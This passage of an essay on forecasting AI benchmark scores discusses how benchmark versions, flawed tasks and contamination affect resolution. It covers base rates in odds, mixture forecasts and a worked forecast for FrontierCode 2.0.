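That worked only in part. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36%, while OpenAI's Operator's fell from 38% to 31%. No single correction can convert old scores to new ones if they move in opposite directions. Operator had half as many steps per task in the newer test, but this probably mattered little, since going from 50 steps to 100 added just 0.1 points.

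In June 2026 XLANG Lab introduced OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes as a separate, harder benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original. A question that asks only for "the best OSWorld score" could now refer to any of three tests.

SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value even though its tasks stayed the same. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. That would leave about 84% of the tasks sound, a practical ceiling below the survey's median forecast of 88%. The record of 80.9% was also closer to that ceiling than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% faulty tasks implied.

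Models could still pass that ceiling by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Later scores of up to 95% therefore don't prove that the faulty tasks were sound after all.

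OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the benchmark's top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Someone who moved a forecast to SWE-Bench Pro in February would have faced the same problem again before the end of the year.

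Sometimes a benchmark's designers replace it. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI system's changes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the drops differed so much, a forecaster could not have worked out the new scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the old ones.

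Companies also change what they report. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped that category, so the question never resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected a similar question about chemical, biological and nuclear risks to end up ambiguous too, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists it as resolved "Yes".

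### What the question has to settle

People can agree on the published scores and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. *AI 2027* predicted 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged these forecasts accurate to within weeks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82% at the end of September. A commenter replied that the 62% came from the revised OSWorld, and put the best score on the original at roughly 56%. The commenter also doubted that the 82% should count, since the system made several attempts in parallel and used a scoring model to choose between them. On that reading, progress was at least a third slower than predicted.

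Choosing between attempts can be fair. The AI Digest survey accepted the best of 128 attempts on RE-Bench, where people can usually measure their own results too, but refused o3's best-of-five score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where the tests are hidden. The disputed 82% falls between these cases, because the system chose its answer without the hidden tests. A rule that only specifies "one attempt" leaves such a score open to argument, so it is better to specify who may choose the answer and what they may see.

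| What to fix | How it can change the result | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Operator scored 38% on the old OSWorld and 31% on the new one | Give the release date, and say what happens if the tasks change |
| Attempts | o3's 71.7% came from the best of five | One submission per task, which the system may choose without seeing the scorer |
| Cost limit | o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified, depending on how many steps it could take | Set a limit, or state that there is none |
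| Tools | ChatGPT Agent, which had web search, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system had | List the permitted tools, and ban searches for published solutions |
| Training data | GPT-5.2 remembered details of SWE-bench Verified tasks | Exclude scores that contamination has clearly raised |
| Who reports | o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's test and at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's | Name the leaderboard, or accept developers' official figures |

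A cost limit tied to human wages needs a rule for tasks that the system fails. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market that matches a question in AI Digest's second survey, gives one. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that people would do for $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and an AI system solves six. The limit starts at $210, the total human cost of the six cheapest tasks. Each of the four unsolved tasks adds $60, the cost of the most expensive of those six. The system's score counts if the whole run cost no more than $450.

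Rules can't cover every case, as the tasks missing from the 2025 survey's RE-Bench and Cybench results showed. Manifold's rules therefore give one person, Eli Lifland, the final say. Lifland also judged the survey, and AI Futures Project says that is why Lifland stayed anonymous on its leaderboard.

### How fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks

After settling the rules, a forecaster can look at how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks when they were new. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That gain of about 42 points would be impossible on a benchmark that starts at 70%, where only 30 points remain.

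Odds make such gains easier to compare. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, so a score of 80% has odds of 4. If scores follow the S-curve, a given gain in capability multiplies a benchmark's odds by the same factor, whatever the starting score.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months between | Odds multiplied by | Same multiple from a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
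| RE-Bench, as a share of 1.82 | 34% | 62% | 12 | 3 | 76% |
| OSWorld | 12.2% | 38.1% | 9 | 4 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 74.9% | 12 | 6 | 86% |
| LAMBADA | 7.3% | 49% | Up to 12 | 12 | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 13 | 93% |
| MATH | 6.9% | 50.3% | About 15 | 14 | 93% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40.7% | About 14 | 34 | 97% |

The median of 12 is probably too high as a general base rate. People talk about these benchmarks partly because their scores rose so fast, whereas a test whose scores stayed flat for a year attracts little attention and is easy to leave out. The increase also depends on the time window. Twelve months after MATH came out, its highest published score was still 6.9%, so its odds had not risen.

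Multiples calculated from very low scores are also unreliable. FrontierMath's odds would have risen 68-fold if its first score had been 1% instead of 2%, and 22-fold if it had been 3%. For the three benchmarks that started above 20%, the multiples range from 3 to 13. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to benchmarks in the same field with similar starting scores, even if there are only two or three of them.

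No such table covers every benchmark. In a podcast, Epoch AI's staff say that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate. But models had solved many of the early tasks in Epoch's own MirrorCode before its release. A forecast for a benchmark that doesn't exist yet should therefore allow for a high first score.

### Forecasting a common scale first

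Another approach is to forecast general capability and convert it to a score afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious target, since it has no ceiling and keeps going when individual benchmarks saturate. The Manifold market gave these probabilities for the highest index score at the end of 2026:

| Index score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 6% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% |
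| 170 to 175 | 29% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% |
| 180 or more | 14% |

The traders' median was about 172, roughly 6 points above September's highest score, GPT-6 Astra's 166. One or two new models could easily add that much.

Converting an index forecast into a benchmark score again requires an estimate of the benchmark's slope. If the index follows its recent trend and rises by 15.5 points in a year, a benchmark that starts at 50% reaches about 77% with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and 96% with one as steep as ARC-AGI's. These gains multiply the odds by 3.4 and 27, close to the range in the table of earlier benchmarks. An error of three points in the index forecast matters less, since it would move the result on the shallow benchmark only to 73% or 81%.

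The index can change too. Manifold's rules mention 37 benchmarks, while Epoch AI now counts 41. If Epoch AI revises its method, Manifold will use the latest official figures, but the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Forecasters can reduce this risk by predicting the best model's lead over a fixed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, with both scores taken from the same version of the index. That lead stays the same if a revision raises every score by five points, but not if it stretches the scale.

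The index is most useful to someone who cares about AI progress in general rather than one test. For a single benchmark, it gives a sensible rate of progress, but the forecaster still needs evidence about that benchmark.

### Predicting a score from a description

If nobody has run a benchmark, its description may be the only evidence of how models will score. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one can infer from such a description. The researchers collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had a language model describe the test behind each score and how it was run, leaving out the test's name and all results. GPT-5 then read each description and predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

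| Test of the method | GPT-5's average error | Error from always guessing the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2023 and 2024 | 14.7 points | 21.4 points |
| Papers from 2025 | 14.8 points | 23.0 points |
| 79 newly released results | 15.0 points | 25.5 points |

GPT-5's errors are similar for old and new papers, so it wasn't simply recalling published results. It did almost as well on newly introduced datasets, with an average error of 15.1 points. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each, with an average error of 19.6 points, but seven people are too few to say much about human experts.

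GPT-5 was better at ranking. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same benchmark, GPT-5 predicted which part had the lower score far more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. About a third of its 100 largest errors came from relying too much on the score that random guessing would give. Another third came from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps, which is worrying for anyone applying the method to agents.

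The method also predicts only how a known model will score, while a forecaster needs to know how later models will score. An error of about 15 points in the first score matters much more near the bottom of the scale than in the middle. Suppose a year of progress multiplies the odds by 6. If the predicted first score is 65% and the true one is 50%, the forecast for a year later will be 92% instead of 86%. If the predicted score is 15% and the true one is 2%, the forecast will be 51% instead of 11%. A forecaster can probably tell from a description whether a planned benchmark will start near the bottom or the middle of the scale, but a result from even a small sample of the tasks is better evidence.

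### Mixing a slow and a fast scenario

All of these methods leave a wide range of possible scores, and a single bell curve is a poor way to express it. The curve has to be centred somewhere, and it gives almost no probability to results far from its centre. A mixture combines two curves:

P(score above s) = w × P(score above s if progress is fast) + (1 − w) × P(score above s if progress is slow)

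Here w is the probability of the fast scenario. The 2021 forecasts for MATH show why this helps. A bell curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 4 points gives practically no chance of a score above 50%. A forecaster could instead have kept 75% of the probability on that curve and spread the other 25% evenly over scores from 15% to 75%, in case a large company made a serious attempt. The chance of a score above 50% would then have been about 10%.

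This precaution has little downside. Forecasting contests often use a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual result. If progress had been slow, the mixture would have scored at most ln(1/0.75), or 0.29, lower than the bell curve alone. For the actual result of 50.3%, it would have scored 41 units higher. Even a badly chosen fast scenario would have beaten a curve that ruled the result out, though a good one is easy to pick now that Minerva's result is known.

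Forecasters still have to use judgement to set the weight w, and the best guides are base rates and the range of plausible slopes. A forecaster who puts 25% on a fast scenario every time will predict scores that are too high on well-studied benchmarks.

### A forecast for FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0 is a good test case because it was about five weeks old in early December 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, and Cognition says they spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution is scored on a weighted list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any that would block a maintainer from accepting it.

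The question is what the highest score will be on 30 November 2027, under these rules:

- **Version:** The tasks and grading of 27 October 2026 count. If Cognition corrects them under the same name, new scores count only if it has rerun at least two older models, so that people can see how far scores moved.
- **Attempts:** Each run submits one solution per task, and the score is the average over runs. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists averages of five attempts for the previous version.
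- **Cost and tools:** There is no cost limit, which avoids having to estimate what a developer would charge for each task. Any scaffold is allowed, but the system may not look up the project's own fix.
- **Training data:** A score doesn't count if Cognition or the developer finds that the model trained on the tasks.
- **Who reports:** Scores from Cognition count, and so do official figures from a model's developer, including those for unreleased models.
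- **Replacement:** If Cognition stops testing new models on version 2.0, the highest eligible score published by the deadline stands.

The rule about whose reports count already affects the forecast's starting point. The best score at launch was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so under these rules the forecast starts from 49.1%.

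There is some evidence that the benchmark is steep. Claude Opus 5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times Kimi K3's on version 1.1 and 3.9 times Kimi K3's on version 2.0, which would make the S-curve about three times as steep on version 2.0 for these two models. But the gap may partly reflect how their developers trained them. Version 2.0 also draws on 55% more projects and more kinds of task, which might spread out the difficulty, making the curve less steep. So it seems reasonable to give slow and fast progress equal weight.

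The ceiling on scores is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% to 42% on different benchmarks. FrontierCode's designers checked their work unusually carefully, and in 80% of the tasks their reference solution differs from the one the project adopted. Still, a good solution can lose points on criteria that maintainers might disagree about. A practical ceiling of 90% is a guess, so the forecast should leave some probability above it.

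With that ceiling and a gain of 15.5 index points, the score would reach about 72% in a year if the slope is like WeirdML's, and about 87% if it is like ARC-AGI's. The slow scenario is centred on 72%, and the fast one is centred slightly below 87% because few benchmarks are as steep as ARC-AGI.

In a third scenario, a new version replaces FrontierCode 2.0 and developers stop testing on the old one early. Cognition released version 2.0 about four months after the first FrontierCode, so a successor before the end of November 2027 is quite likely. But Cognition would have less reason to abandon version 2.0 while scores are still low, and developers often keep reporting scores on an older version for a while. A 20% chance that testing stops early enough to keep the record score lower seems about right.

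| Highest score | Retired early (20%) | Slow (40%) | Fast (40%) | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| 60% to 70% | 35% | 30% | 5% | 21% |
| 70% to 80% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 80% to 90% | 5% | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Above 90% | 0% | 5% | 25% | 12% |

The median forecast is about 76%, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 58% to 92%. If the odds rose as they did on SWE-bench Verified in its first year, the score would reach 85%. The median is lower than that mainly because of the assumed ceiling. The chance of early retirement lowers the median by only about three points, but it accounts for two-thirds of the probability below 60%.

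A forecast like this needs revising well before it resolves. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes how soon Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 began to look too conservative. Deciding in advance what will trigger a revision makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

| Result | Revision |
|---|---|
| A score above 62% by 1 March 2027 | Move weight to the fast scenario |
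| No score above 55% by 1 June 2027, although Cognition is still testing new models | Move most of the fast scenario's weight to the slow one |
| An audit finds that over 20% of tasks reject good solutions, and Cognition leaves them unchanged | Lower the ceiling, and cut the probability above 80% sharply |
| Cognition corrects the tasks, and the scores of rerun models move by more than 3 points | Start again from the corrected scores |
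| The same model gains 10 points or more from a larger budget or a better scaffold | Raise the probability of high scores, since other models may gain too |
| Cognition releases a successor and stops testing on version 2.0 | Move most of the probability close to the last published score |

The March threshold lies between the two paths, which reach about 56% and 66% by then. Suppose a score above 62% has a 70% chance on the fast path and a 15% chance on the slow one, and that early retirement is equally likely on either path. Such a score would raise the weight of the fast scenario from 40% to 66% and the median forecast to a little over 80%.
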